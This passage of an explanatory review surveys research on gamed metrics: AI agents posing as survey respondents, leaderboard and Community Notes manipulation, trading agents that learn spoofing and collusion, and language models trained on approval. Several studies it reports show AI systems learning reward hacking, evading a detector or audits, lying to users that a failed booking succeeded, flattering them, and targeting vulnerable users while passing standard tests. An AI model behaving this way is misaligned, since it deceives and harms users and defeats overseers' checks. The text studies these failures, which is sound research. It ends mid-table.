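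Surveys are more exposed because they exist to count answers. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that answers questionnaires as an invented person. It remembers its earlier answers, so the person's background and opinions stay consistent. The agent passed 99.8 per cent of standard attention checks, which are questions meant to catch careless or automated respondents. Westwood calculated that 10 to 52 such respondents would have been enough to change the predicted winner in seven national polls before the 2024 US election. So few would have been enough because the polls were close. A two-point lead among 1,500 people, for example, is 30 respondents.

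Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) reply that Westwood's article and two later ones overstate the danger and confuse separate risks. The journal that published Westwood's article rejected their reply. One of them works for Prolific, which recruits people for online studies, and another used to advise it, so they have an interest in the matter. Still, Westwood's experiment shows what an agent can do if someone sends it into a survey, but not how many respondents in ordinary surveys are agents. Polls that draw people at random from a list of addresses are also harder to flood than those that accept volunteers, because a manipulator cannot choose to take part.

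On social sites, a fake vote can attract real ones. In a 2013 experiment, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor gave randomly chosen comments on a news site a single upvote as soon as they appeared. The next reader was 32 per cent more likely to upvote them, and their final scores were 25 per cent higher on average. Readers tended to correct fake downvotes. The fake upvotes had a much stronger effect than He and colleagues found for fake stars on GitHub, perhaps because people think less before voting on a comment than before choosing software.

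### A leaderboard run on votes

Since 2023 the website Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, has ranked AI models by public vote. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site then reveals the models' names. It turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates the chance that one competitor beats another from the difference between their scores:

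P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A)/400))

A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64 per cent of the time. The method accounts for each opponent's strength, so a model can't reach the top just by beating weak ones.

AI companies advertise their positions on the leaderboard, so they have a reason to raise their scores by any means available. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of two million votes on 243 models and found that some companies had tested many unreleased variants on the site under false names, without having to publish the scores of those they abandoned. Meta tested 27 in the weeks before it released Llama 4, and Google tested ten over about three months.

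Publishing only the best of many variants raises the score partly through luck, which tends to inflate the highest of several scores. If 27 variants were equally good and each score had a standard error of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting two identical copies of a model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models scored between them.

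In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that the two scores were within each other's margin of error. That is true but does not answer the criticism, because a company that can choose between two noisy scores benefits from the noise. LMArena's objection to the estimated size of the effect is stronger. Singh and colleagues put the gain from private testing at about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 for twenty in another. Both figures come from simulations, and LMArena points out that the result depends on how much the researchers chose to make the simulated variants differ. Its own estimate is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, enough to raise an even chance of winning to 51.6 per cent, and it says this advantage disappears as new votes arrive.

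Collecting new votes corrects for a variant that scored well by luck, but not for one that voters prefer even though it is no more useful. In April 2025 LMArena found that the version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had entered was customised "to optimize for human preference", and said Meta should have made this clearer, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI. More votes from the same public would have confirmed such a model's high score. LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model, but Arena does this only to the extent that its voters want what other users want.

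Singh and colleagues also trained models on different amounts of Arena data. Raising its share from zero to 70 per cent increased a model's win rate from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent on ArenaHard, a fixed set of questions drawn from the site, but helped little on other tasks. LMArena replies that an AI judge, not people, scores ArenaHard, so the result may not carry over to the leaderboard. It also denies that large companies got special treatment, saying that any developer could test as many variants as the site could handle. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and the company behind Arena sells evaluations to AI developers.

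Willison criticised the operators' first replies for ignoring the selective publication of scores. The unpublished scores would have helped readers distinguish a company that needed 27 attempts to produce one strong model from one that needed two.

Outsiders could also try to rig the votes. The site hides the models' names to prevent this, but two studies found that an attacker could often identify the models anyway. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimates from simulations that roughly a thousand votes could move a leading model by several places if the site had no defences against automated voting. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) puts the number in the hundreds. The first study's researchers worked on stronger protection with the site's operators, who said at the time that they knew of no actual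 attempt to rig the votes.

Arena has since changed several rules. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records a filter against statistically abnormal voters, added in September 2025, and a "preliminary" label for models tested privately before release. The label stays until enough people have voted on the public version, which addresses lucky scores from private testing. Arena's current rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, require a company that wants a score before release to confirm in writing that it will release the same model. Arena removes the model if it differs. But companies may still test several variants in private, where only they see the results, and release whichever one voters like best.

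In June 2026 Arena added a leaderboard for AI agents that uses records of behaviour as well as votes. One of its measures, steerability, originally checked whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it. A model that made more mistakes had more chances to pass, and one that got everything right earned no credit. Arena changed the formula in September to count every turn it could judge.

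### Crediting agreement across a divide

X's Community Notes is designed to give less weight to votes from one side. Users write short notes about misleading posts, and other users rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X uses a form of bridging that rewards agreement between people who usually disagree. If it simply counted the ratings, a large or determined political group could publish any note it liked. Meta, TikTok and Google have since adopted similar systems.

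The algorithm predicts every rating from a few numbers, using a technique called matrix factorisation:

predicted rating = μ + *i*(rater) + *i*(note) + *f*(rater) × *f*(note)

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and *i*(rater) is how generous a particular rater is. The two *f* terms place raters and notes on a single scale of viewpoints, which in practice usually resembles the political spectrum. Their product is positive when rater and note lean the same way. The term *i*(note) is the helpfulness that generosity and viewpoint cannot explain. X normally displays a note only if *i*(note) exceeds 0.40.

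Nobody tells the algorithm who is on which side. It finds the values that make the predictions closest to all the actual ratings, with a penalty for large values:

total = Σ (actual rating − predicted rating)² + penalties on the squares of μ, *i* and *f*

Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, give the penalty weights as 0.15 for μ and the *i* terms and 0.03 for the *f* terms. Explaining a rating by viewpoint therefore incurs a smaller penalty than explaining it by the note's quality.

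Suppose μ and the raters' generosity predict a rating of 0.4, so each "helpful" rating leaves 0.6 to explain. If every rater has a viewpoint of −1, and we hold the raters' values fixed, the fit with the smallest penalty attributes five times as much of the remainder to viewpoint as to the note, so the note's score can't rise above 0.1 however many of these raters approve of it. But if equal numbers of raters at −1 and +1 find the note helpful, viewpoint can't explain the agreement, and the score rises towards 0.6 as ratings accumulate, so a few dozen ratings from both sides raise it more than a thousand from one side.

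This protection depends on the algorithm placing raters correctly, which it does using only their past ratings. A coordinated group could rate other notes in ways that make its members look politically diverse, then have them all support the same note. In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) estimated from historical data that fewer than ten ratings of this kind could push up to 10.7 per cent of notes with below-median scores over the threshold. They also found that a "not helpful" rating can occasionally raise a note's score, which no voting system should allow.

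The estimate covers only the core algorithm. X has other defences, such as checks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes together, and a note that wrongly appears in public will attract honest ratings that may remove it. Four of the paper's authors work on Community Notes, and X has introduced a remedy they developed. It recalculates each note's score using only ratings that X asked contributors for, and blocks the note if this score differs too much from the ordinary one. This stops manipulators from choosing where their votes count, much as a pollster does by drawing names at random.

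Another weakness is that the algorithm places viewpoints on a single scale. A note can win support from left and right while dividing people by nationality or religion, and the algorithm may not detect that division. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) reports that X keeps one dimension to avoid fitting noise and expects to add more as its data grow. Selvam and colleagues say that, with more dimensions, the algorithm might start rewarding agreement between people who differ only in their taste for humour or writing style.

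X also gives contributors a reason to misreport their opinions. Since September 2022, their eligibility to write notes has depended partly on whether their ratings match the final outcome. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings before and after this change. The share of raters on the minority side fell from 41.6 to 36.2 per cent, and the remaining minority raters moved closer to the centre. Among 1,202 people active in both periods, the correlation between their ratings and how well each note matched their viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

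The researchers interpret this as strategic conformity. If they are right, some contributors now report what they expect the majority to say, which removes the disagreement the algorithm relies on. Other changes around that time could also explain the pattern. Elon Musk took over Twitter in October 2022 and the system was expanding, so the posts people were rating may have changed. Alimohammadi and colleagues suggest trusting raters whose judgements are consistent, even when they disagree with the majority.

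A minority of raters can also block good notes. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published code on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes. When about 12 per cent of raters consistently marked down notes they found helpful, the system published no helpful notes. X's filter removes raters who often disagree with the outcome, but above that share the dishonest raters had shifted the outcome, so the filter no longer caught them. The simulation depends on assumptions about how people rate, and real saboteurs might be fewer or less consistent. Even with only honest raters, the algorithm left more than 40 per cent of the helpful notes unpublished in simulations with a realistic number of ratings.

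Chuai and colleagues found that 30.2 per cent of 43,782 notes that X displayed between late 2022 and mid-2024 later disappeared. Once a note became public, raters who usually agreed with its author supported it more, and those who usually disagreed rated it more negatively. This split suggests that many people were rating the note's politics, though some of the notes that disappeared may have deserved to be removed.

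By January 2025 contributors had written 1.85 million notes, and X was displaying 7.9 per cent of them. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) examines 529,847 notes that had passed every other main test but scored below the 0.40 threshold. About a third had ratings favourable enough to pass but too few of them, and the formula penalises scores based on little evidence. Raising the threshold or requiring more ratings would make false agreement harder to manufacture, but it would also delay or block more notes like these. Earlier research cited by Alimohammadi and colleagues found that a note reduces a post's reposts by about half if it appears within 12 hours, but by less than a tenth if it appears after about two days.

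## Trading and pricing programs that learn to manipulate

Someone who buys Bitcoin in the last ten seconds to win a bet on its price is deliberately manipulating that price. A trading program trained only to make money starts with no plan to manipulate prices, and its designer may not want it to learn how. Researchers have mostly used simulated markets to study whether it will, because there they can record every order and nobody loses real money.

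### An agent that learned to spoof

Most exchanges keep an *order book*, a list of offers to buy and sell that nobody has yet accepted. Many traders watch it for hints about where the price is going. *Spoofing* means placing orders to mislead those traders and cancelling them before anyone accepts. Suppose someone owns 1,000 shares and the best offer to buy is $10.00. They offer to buy 50,000 more at $9.99. Other traders take this for heavy demand and raise their own offers to $10.05. The spoofer sells the 1,000 shares at that price, making an extra $50, and cancels the large order. If the price falls before the spoofer cancels, somebody may accept the large order.

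Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, simulated a market with 1,010 traders. A thousand of them traded on private estimates of the share's value and ignored the order book. The other ten were fast traders who used the book to predict short-term price movements, so a spoofer could fool only them. Byrd wrote a spoofing program by hand and used its orders to train a recogniser, a neural network that scores from 0 to 1 how closely a sequence of 20 orders and cancellations resembles spoofing. The recogniser made 37 mistakes on about 522,000 new sequences.

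Byrd then replaced the spoofing program with a Q-learning agent whose reward was its trading profit, minus a small charge for each request to the exchange. The agent could buy or sell at the current price, place offers to buy slightly below it, refresh or cancel those offers, or do nothing. A restricted version could only buy or sell at the current price or do nothing, so it could not spoof. Each agent trained for ten simulated days before Byrd measured its results.

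| Agent | Recogniser's score | Agent's daily profit | Average daily loss of the nine slower fast traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unable to spoof | 0.000 | $405 | $1,776 |
| Unconstrained | 0.755 | $61,764 | $756,587 |
| Reward reduced for spoofing | 0.072 | $19,987 | $86,130 |
| Suspicious actions made less likely | 0.043 | $21,871 | $83,964 |

The unconstrained agent learned to spoof without being explicitly rewarded for it, and it earned about 150 times as much as the restricted agent. Its profit was a small part of the disruption. The ten fast traders together lost about $7 million a day, and nearly all of that went to the thousand other traders, whom the fast traders had probably been exploiting.

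The last two rows show two ways of using the recogniser during training. One multiplies the profit from a successful trade by one minus the recogniser's score, so a $1,000 gain that follows orders scoring 0.9 counts as $100. The other makes the agent less likely to choose an action that would make its recent orders look like spoofing. Both methods cut the recogniser's score by at least 90% and the agent's profit by about two-thirds.

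Byrd concludes that these two agents stayed profitable without learning to spoof, but the size of their profits leaves room for doubt. An honest strategy that Byrd wrote by hand earned $517 a day. The guided agents earned about forty times as much, and the fast traders lost about fifty times as much as they did alongside the honest strategy. The agents may have found an honest strategy that Byrd had missed, or a kind of manipulation that the recogniser misses. The recogniser uses only the type and direction of each order, and it was trained on variations of one hand-written program. Its score is also a proxy signal, and an agent trained against it can gain by escaping detection. Byrd acknowledges that the method can only discourage behaviour the recogniser detects.

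How much an agent discovers also depends on what its designer gives it. In the earlier *Learning Unfair Trading*, Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015) gave a simulated trader a separate "manipulative buy" action that could remove an obstacle to trading. They laid out the problem so that manipulation could be worthwhile, then calculated when it was. Because the action was supplied, the study cannot show whether an agent would invent spoofing, but it does show what would deter one. Raising the cost of every manipulative action from 1 to 4.53 made honest trading best everywhere, even though it took four steps to reach a goal that spoofing reached in two. Making manipulation fail nine times out of ten did not make honest trading best everywhere. But the model imposes the cost every time an agent manipulates. If regulators caught one spoofer in a hundred, the fine would have to be about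 a hundred times as large to have the same average effect.

Byrd's agent had to combine ordinary actions into a spoofing strategy, which is better evidence of discovery. But it had only six actions to choose from, and the other traders were easy to fool. Cartea (2023) addresses the second limitation in *Can Algorithms Learn to Manipulate the Order Book in Electronic Markets?* The paper works out the conditions under which a learning algorithm will start to spoof and compares them with Nasdaq data. Conditions on Nasdaq favoured such learning. This makes accidental spoofing plausible outside a simulation, but it is not evidence that any program on Nasdaq has done it.

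### Benchmarks, small purchases and social media

An agent can also profit from manipulation while losing money on its trades. Shearer and Rauterberg (2022), in *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, simulated a trader whose outside holdings paid according to a benchmark calculated from market trades. The trader used either simple manipulation rules or strategies learned by deep reinforcement learning. It did worse on its trades but gained much more on its outside holdings, as the Bitcoin traders on Polymarket seem to have done. Counting those holdings, the market's traders were better off in total. Those who lost included anyone outside the market with the opposite stake in the benchmark, so a regulator who looked only at the traders could mistake the manipulation for an improvement.

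Another scheme is the *pump and dump*, in which a trader drives up the price of something they own and then sells it. In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) built a market where this is possible without deceiving anybody. An order 20 times as large moves the price only about 1.35 times as far, so a trader can push the price up cheaply with many small purchases and then sell everything at once. After 500 practice rounds, a learning agent bought in each of the first 20 steps and sold everything in the final step.

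Whether this made money depended on how much the price moved for other reasons. With moderate random movement, the agent made a small but statistically significant profit, while a rival method lost money despite being given the correct form of the market's equations and estimating their parameters from 500 sample trades. When random movement was large, no method made a significant profit, even with perfect knowledge of the market. The reward formula also encouraged the agent's trading pattern, because as printed it credits each purchase. When the researchers reversed the sign, the agent sold first and bought back at the end. Either order can make money in this market, but the formula's influence makes this result weaker evidence than Byrd's that an agent can discover manipulation on its own.

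A trading program connected to a language model can try to change what other traders believe. Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, gave a learning agent two controls. One set how many shares to buy or sell, and the other set the mood, from extremely negative to extremely positive, of social media posts written by a language model. A second trader read a feed containing these posts and traded on their overall mood. The agent was instructed only to maximise its reward and had no information about what its controls meant.

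Posting raised the agent's average profit from about $530 to $800 a day, with increases for seven of the nine stocks tested. The second trader's losses grew by 14 per cent. The size of the agent's gain is uncertain because the standard deviation of its profits exceeded the average for every stock. Byrd tested the agent only on the hours of data it had trained on. The second trader followed fixed rules and could not learn to distrust the feed, whereas a real trader probably would after losing money.

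### Sellers that keep prices high together

Programs can also distort prices jointly. Two petrol stations that compete hard will each undercut the other until a further cut no longer pays. If both instead keep their prices high without any agreement, economists call it *tacit collusion*. The threat of punishment sustains it. Suppose each station earns 10 a week at the high price. A station that undercuts the other earns 15 in the first week, but if its rival responds with a price war, it earns only 4 in each of the next two weeks. It then earns 23 over the three weeks, instead of the 30 it would have earned at the high price.

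In 2020 the economists Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello showed that simple programs can learn to do this. Two Q-learning sellers set prices repeatedly and could not communicate. Each kept a table with an estimate of the long-run profit from every price it might charge, given both sellers' previous prices. After each round it revised one entry:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + γ × best estimate for the next round)

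Here α sets how fast the seller learns and γ sets how much it values future profit. Because the table records the rival's last price, a seller can learn to charge less after being undercut. The rival then gradually learns that undercutting leads to low-profit rounds. The sellers' profits typically ended up 70 to 90 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. When the researchers forced one seller to cut its price, the other cut too, and both then returned to high prices over several rounds.

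Learning took about 850,000 rounds with one typical choice of settings, or 97 years at one price change an hour. A firm could train its program in a simulation, but the program would then compete with rivals unlike the ones it had trained against.

Whether pricing programs learn to collude also depends on the learning method, so a firm's choice of method may prevent collusion. Q-learning revises its estimate only for the price it has just charged. In 2022 John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that sellers charged much more competitive prices if they also worked out what other prices would have earned. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, cite further work in which more advanced learning methods settled closer to competitive prices.

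Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji studied the same problem among traders in a 2025 working paper. Their AI traders are given an asset's true value, while other traders buy and sell at random. A dealer sets the price after seeing only the total of all orders. The informed traders profit from their information, but larger orders reveal more of it to the dealer. If they all place smaller orders, they share a larger profit and the price reveals less about the asset's value. With Tran and Yu's settings for two informed traders, the total of orders can account for 67 per cent of the variation in the asset's value under competition, but only 53 per cent under full collusion.

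Dou and colleagues found two ways such traders come to hold back. When there is little random trading, the others can tell from the price if one trader trades too aggressively, and they respond by trading more aggressively themselves. When there is a lot, they cannot distinguish aggressive trading from random trading, but the learning method produces the same restraint by mistake. Suppose a large order earns 10 on average with a standard deviation of 20, and a small one earns 8 with a standard deviation of 4. After four tries of each, the large order will have the lower average profit 42 per cent of the time. A trader that then stops placing large orders never collects the data that would correct the error.

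Tran and Yu repeated the experiment and found strong evidence that the learning error made the traders hold back. When the researchers made one trader trade harder, its profit rose and the other trader did not react. Traders that ignored all future profits held back even more, although the threat of punishment could not have influenced them. In a market with little random trading, the other trader reacted somewhat, but trading harder still raised profit. Prices become less informative whether the cause is the learning error or the threat of punishment, but the remedies differ. A better learning method would correct the error but might not stop traders that really do punish one another.

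### Language models as sellers

Firms are beginning to let language models set prices, because the models can follow written instructions and need no training in the market. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer reported in 2024 that sellers run by GPT-4 kept prices above the competitive level. Their evidence that the sellers punished price cuts came partly from correlations between one seller's price and the other's previous price. Tran and Yu found the same correlation in a language model instructed to consider only the current round, even though a seller following that instruction gains nothing by punishing price cuts.

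Their own test is more direct. They copy a running market, keep all the random numbers the same, and force one seller in the copy to cut its price by, say, 10 per cent, from 1.81 to 1.63. Any difference in the rival's behaviour between the copy and the original is then a response to the cut. A seller maximising its current profit would lower its own price by about 40 per cent of the cut, so only a larger response suggests punishment.

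Tran and Yu trained a small language model against three kinds of rival, then paired the trained model with a copy of itself.

| Rival in training | Prices when paired with a copy | Response to a 10 per cent cut |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the model | Near the competitive level | None |
| One that always copies the model's last price | About twice the cost of the product | None |
| One that often undercuts | About twice the cost of the product | Matches it in full |

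The last two pairs earned almost the same profit, about 1.5 times the competitive level, but only the last pair enforced its high prices. The second model had learned to avoid price cuts that would draw retaliation. Its training rival never cut prices first, so the model never learned to respond to a cut, and a seller that undercut it would have gained. But even the third model made a 10 per cent cut unprofitable in only four of nine training runs, and cuts of up to 5 per cent were still profitable.

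No language model found the tougher strategy of starting a price war to deter the rival that undercut it, although this would have been more profitable. In each run, the model tried it at most 23 times in about 40,000 opportunities, too rarely for training to reinforce it. Q-learners, which try every price, found it in 49 of 50 runs but needed 30 times as much experience. A language model's existing habits can therefore keep it from learning some harmful strategies. But Tran and Yu trained small models, and larger ones might explore more.

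Of the untrained models tested as sellers, only OpenAI's GPT-5.2 punished rivals' price cuts. It matched the cuts in full but reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not significantly above the competitive level. Several other models charged high prices, apparently because they settled on round or familiar numbers. Their prices relative to the competitive level changed when the researchers multiplied the currency unit by ten. Customers would overpay in either case, but a model that sets high prices by mistake leaves rivals free to undercut it.

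### Petrol stations in Germany

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu could not see which stations had bought it, so they looked for sudden changes in how often and how quickly each station adjusted its prices. In a 2020 working paper, they estimated that adoption raised profit margins by about 9 per cent at stations with local competitors and had no effect at stations without any. In areas with only two stations, margins did not change if one adopted the software, but rose by 28 per cent if both did.

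The pattern suggests that the software weakened competition. If it had only predicted demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too. Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted it, which would fit programs that slowly learn to avoid price wars.

The study cannot show how the programs did this. The researchers had no access to the software, and could not force a price cut to see whether a rival's program would punish it. A program that quickly matches every cut can keep prices high without having learned anything, because rivals soon see that undercutting is pointless. The estimates also depend on correctly identifying which stations had adopted the software. Stations choose whether to buy it, and the researchers tried to account for this by using adoption decisions across each station's whole brand, but a brand may have changed other things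 at the same time.

### Laws that depend on intent

Under US law, placing an order counts as spoofing only if the trader already intends to cancel it before it is filled. According to Byrd, guidance from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American derivatives markets, says that reckless trading does not count as spoofing. A firm whose program learned to spoof by accident might therefore have broken no rule, even though other traders lost as much as they would have from deliberate spoofing. Competition law has a similar gap, because it is aimed mainly at agreements and two Q-learning sellers have not made one.

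Language models write down reasons for what they do, but these reasons can be poor evidence of intent. Tran and Yu found that models often wrote about price wars or retaliation and then did neither. GPT-5.2 mentioned them in 46 per cent of its responses and did retaliate, but several other models mentioned them without ever doing either. A prosecutor who relied on such notes could accuse a harmless program or miss a harmful one that wrote nothing suspicious.

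One alternative is to judge orders by their effects. The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation covers orders that give, or are likely to give, misleading signals about supply, demand or price, and regulators can impose penalties without proving intent. Another is to regulate what firms do before they release a program. Byrd suggests that regulators recommend or require training with several recognisers, which would at least leave careless firms with fewer excuses. Regulators could also use Tran and Yu's forced price cuts to test whether a pricing program punishes its rivals, whatever its owner intended. They would need a working copy of the program and a realistic simulation of its market.

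## Language models trained on approval, sales and votes

Trading and pricing programs train on profit, which a computer can calculate. No formula measures the quality of a chatbot's answer, so companies ask people which answers they prefer and train the chatbot on their choices. Approval is therefore a proxy for usefulness, but people often approve of answers that tell them they are right.

### How approval becomes a reward

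A developer starts with a *base model*, which has learned only to predict text, and usually trains it on examples of good answers. Raters then pick the better of two answers to the same request. A reward model learns to predict their choices by scoring each answer, using the Bradley–Terry method that Arena uses to rank whole models. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty discourages the language model from drifting too far from its starting point. This process, *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, is vulnerable to the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured.

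One fault that it can produce is *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with users even when they are wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how a mild taste for agreement among raters can become a strong one in the model. If training finds the best balance between reward and penalty, then

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × *e*^(β × reward)

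where β measures how hard the training optimises. Suppose a user suggests a wrong answer, and the model initially goes along with it 20 per cent of the time. When raters compare an agreeing answer with a correcting one, they choose the agreeing one 60 per cent of the time. Bradley–Terry turns this into a difference in reward that multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5^β. The model then agrees 27 per cent of the time when β is 1, 65 per cent when β is 5 and 94 per cent when β is 10, although the raters' preference never rises above 60 per cent. If they had preferred the correction by the same margin, training at β = 10 would have cut agreement to below 1 per cent.

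Training on approval can teach a model to correct people as well as to flatter them. Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others. The researchers suspect that the bias towards agreement is worse when the person who wrote the request also rates the answer, because that person may believe the wrong answer. They did not test this, but it would apply to a chatbot's thumbs-up button.

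Optimising for approval is only one source of sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models at successive stages of training. Every base model already shifted its answer towards a claim in the question, and shifted further if the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. Base models rarely dropped an answer because the user objected, but every later version did so more often. Some of those later versions had been trained only on example answers and not yet on preferences, so optimising for approval cannot be the whole cause of this habit either.

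Measuring sycophancy is difficult too. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) found in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* that when answers to moral questions scored as more socially sycophantic, they were also more receptive, and receptiveness helps people talk across disagreements. A company that penalised every sign of warmth might make its model a worse adviser.

### Two reward models, two bad habits

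What a model learns depends on the reward model it is trained against. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) investigated where the unearned part of a reward comes from. They trained small models from two families, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, against two reward models, one built on each family. The reward models had learned from the same pool of comparisons and were equally accurate, but neither checked facts. The one built on Qwen gave higher scores to confident detail, while the one built on Llama gave higher scores to displays of diligence, such as explaining how to look something up.

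The researchers then asked the trained models ordinary factual questions, as well as questions about roughly 300 studies, laws, companies and other things that do not exist.

| Model | Reward model | Invented details about nonexistent things | Gave no answer to ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Before this training | 83% | 10% |
| Qwen | Built on Qwen | 97% | 10% |
| Qwen | Built on Llama | 17% | 67% |
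| Llama | Before this training | 95% | 21% |
| Llama | Built on Qwen | 100% | 10% |
| Llama | Built on Llama | 30% | 98% |

Training with the reward model built on Llama led the Llama model to answer almost nothing. A developer who tested only for invented details would have missed this and concluded that the reward model had made both trained models more honest. Sycophancy barely changed in any of the four combinations, because neither reward model scored it higher than a correct answer. This fits Shapira and colleagues' account, in which training amplifies only behaviour that earns a higher reward.

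Between 41 and 66 per cent of the gain in reward was not matched by a gain in quality, as judged by two larger reward models. Quality levelled off instead of collapsing, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the penalty for drifting. They also tried auditing some answers against the larger models and penalising the language model for unearned reward. For the same average audit penalty, frequent audits with small penalties worked better than rare audits with large ones. When the rule for selecting answers to audit was predictable, slightly more answers than expected fell just below the threshold, an early sign that the model was learning to avoid audits.

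### Learning which users to manipulate

Ordinary users reveal more about themselves in conversation with a model than paid raters usually do. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when users supply the ratings. They put a safety-trained Llama model with 8 billion parameters through repeated rounds of conversation with simulated users. After each round, they trained it to produce more answers like those that got a thumbs up and fewer like those that got a thumbs down.

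In one setting, the model tried to book a trip for a user, but the booking software returned an error that the user could not see. Users gave poor ratings when the model admitted the error, and within a few rounds it learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In another, users tempted by drugs or violence gave the model better ratings when it encouraged them, and it learned to do so.

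Few real users would reward such advice, so the researchers repeated this last test with only 2 per cent of users rewarding it. The model learned to pick out those users from their background descriptions and encouraged them, while giving the other 98 per cent proper advice. Such behaviour is easy to miss. Someone who read 50 conversations at random would have a 36 per cent chance of seeing no susceptible users. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

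The safeguards gave mixed results. Adding conventional safety data, even as three-quarters of the training material, did little to reduce the harm but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, filtering stopped the lying, but the model steered people away from booking, which is harder to detect.

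The simulated users were also the study's main weakness. Another language model wrote their reactions, and the descriptions of susceptible users portrayed them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The targeting persisted when the researchers left out those descriptions, but vulnerable people could still be much harder to identify in real conversations. Five months after the paper appeared, a company accidentally tested part of this idea on the public.

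### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, and the next day it began restoring the earlier version. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

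The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked useful by itself, but OpenAI thought that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the user ratings had probably contributed. Because the changes were introduced together, its account can't show how much of the problem came from the ratings.

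OpenAI's tests did not stop the release. Scores on its standard evaluations were good, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. But that trial relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of approval used to train the update. YouTube made the same mistake when it cited longer watch time as evidence that recommending by watch time worked. None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but the company trusted the favourable numbers, a decision it later called wrong. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the numbers are good.

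OpenAI said in its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Training on long-term engagement might not be better, because a chatbot could keep people coming back by making them dependent on it. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) reports interviews and focus groups with people who used chatbots for emotional support. Several called theirs a "yes-man", and one wished it would "fight with me a little bit more". Even those who recognised the flattery were drawn to it. Because these accounts don't cover how companies trained the chatbots, they cannot establish that training for engagement caused this behaviour.

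### Moloch's Bargain

Companies may train models on sales, votes or likes instead of ratings. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) simulates all three. Its title alludes to a 2014 Scott Alexander essay on how competition can force people to sacrifice things they value.

In each task, a model worked from a real text. It wrote a sales pitch from an Amazon description of an electronic product, a campaign statement from the biography of a candidate for the US Congress, or a social media post from a news article. Its instructions were to be persuasive while staying faithful to the source. Twenty simulated people each read two versions, commented on them and chose one. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played all twenty, using short biographies of film characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

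El and Zou trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in two ways. *Rejection fine-tuning* trains the model on the version that most of the audience preferred, together with the reasoning the model wrote beforehand. *Text feedback* does the same and also trains the model to predict what each audience member said. Each task used 1,024 source texts for training and another 1,024 for testing.

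This table shows how far each trained model's share of the audience's choices exceeded 50 per cent when it competed with its untrained version.

| Task | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | +0.08 | +0.52 | +6.26 | +5.93 |
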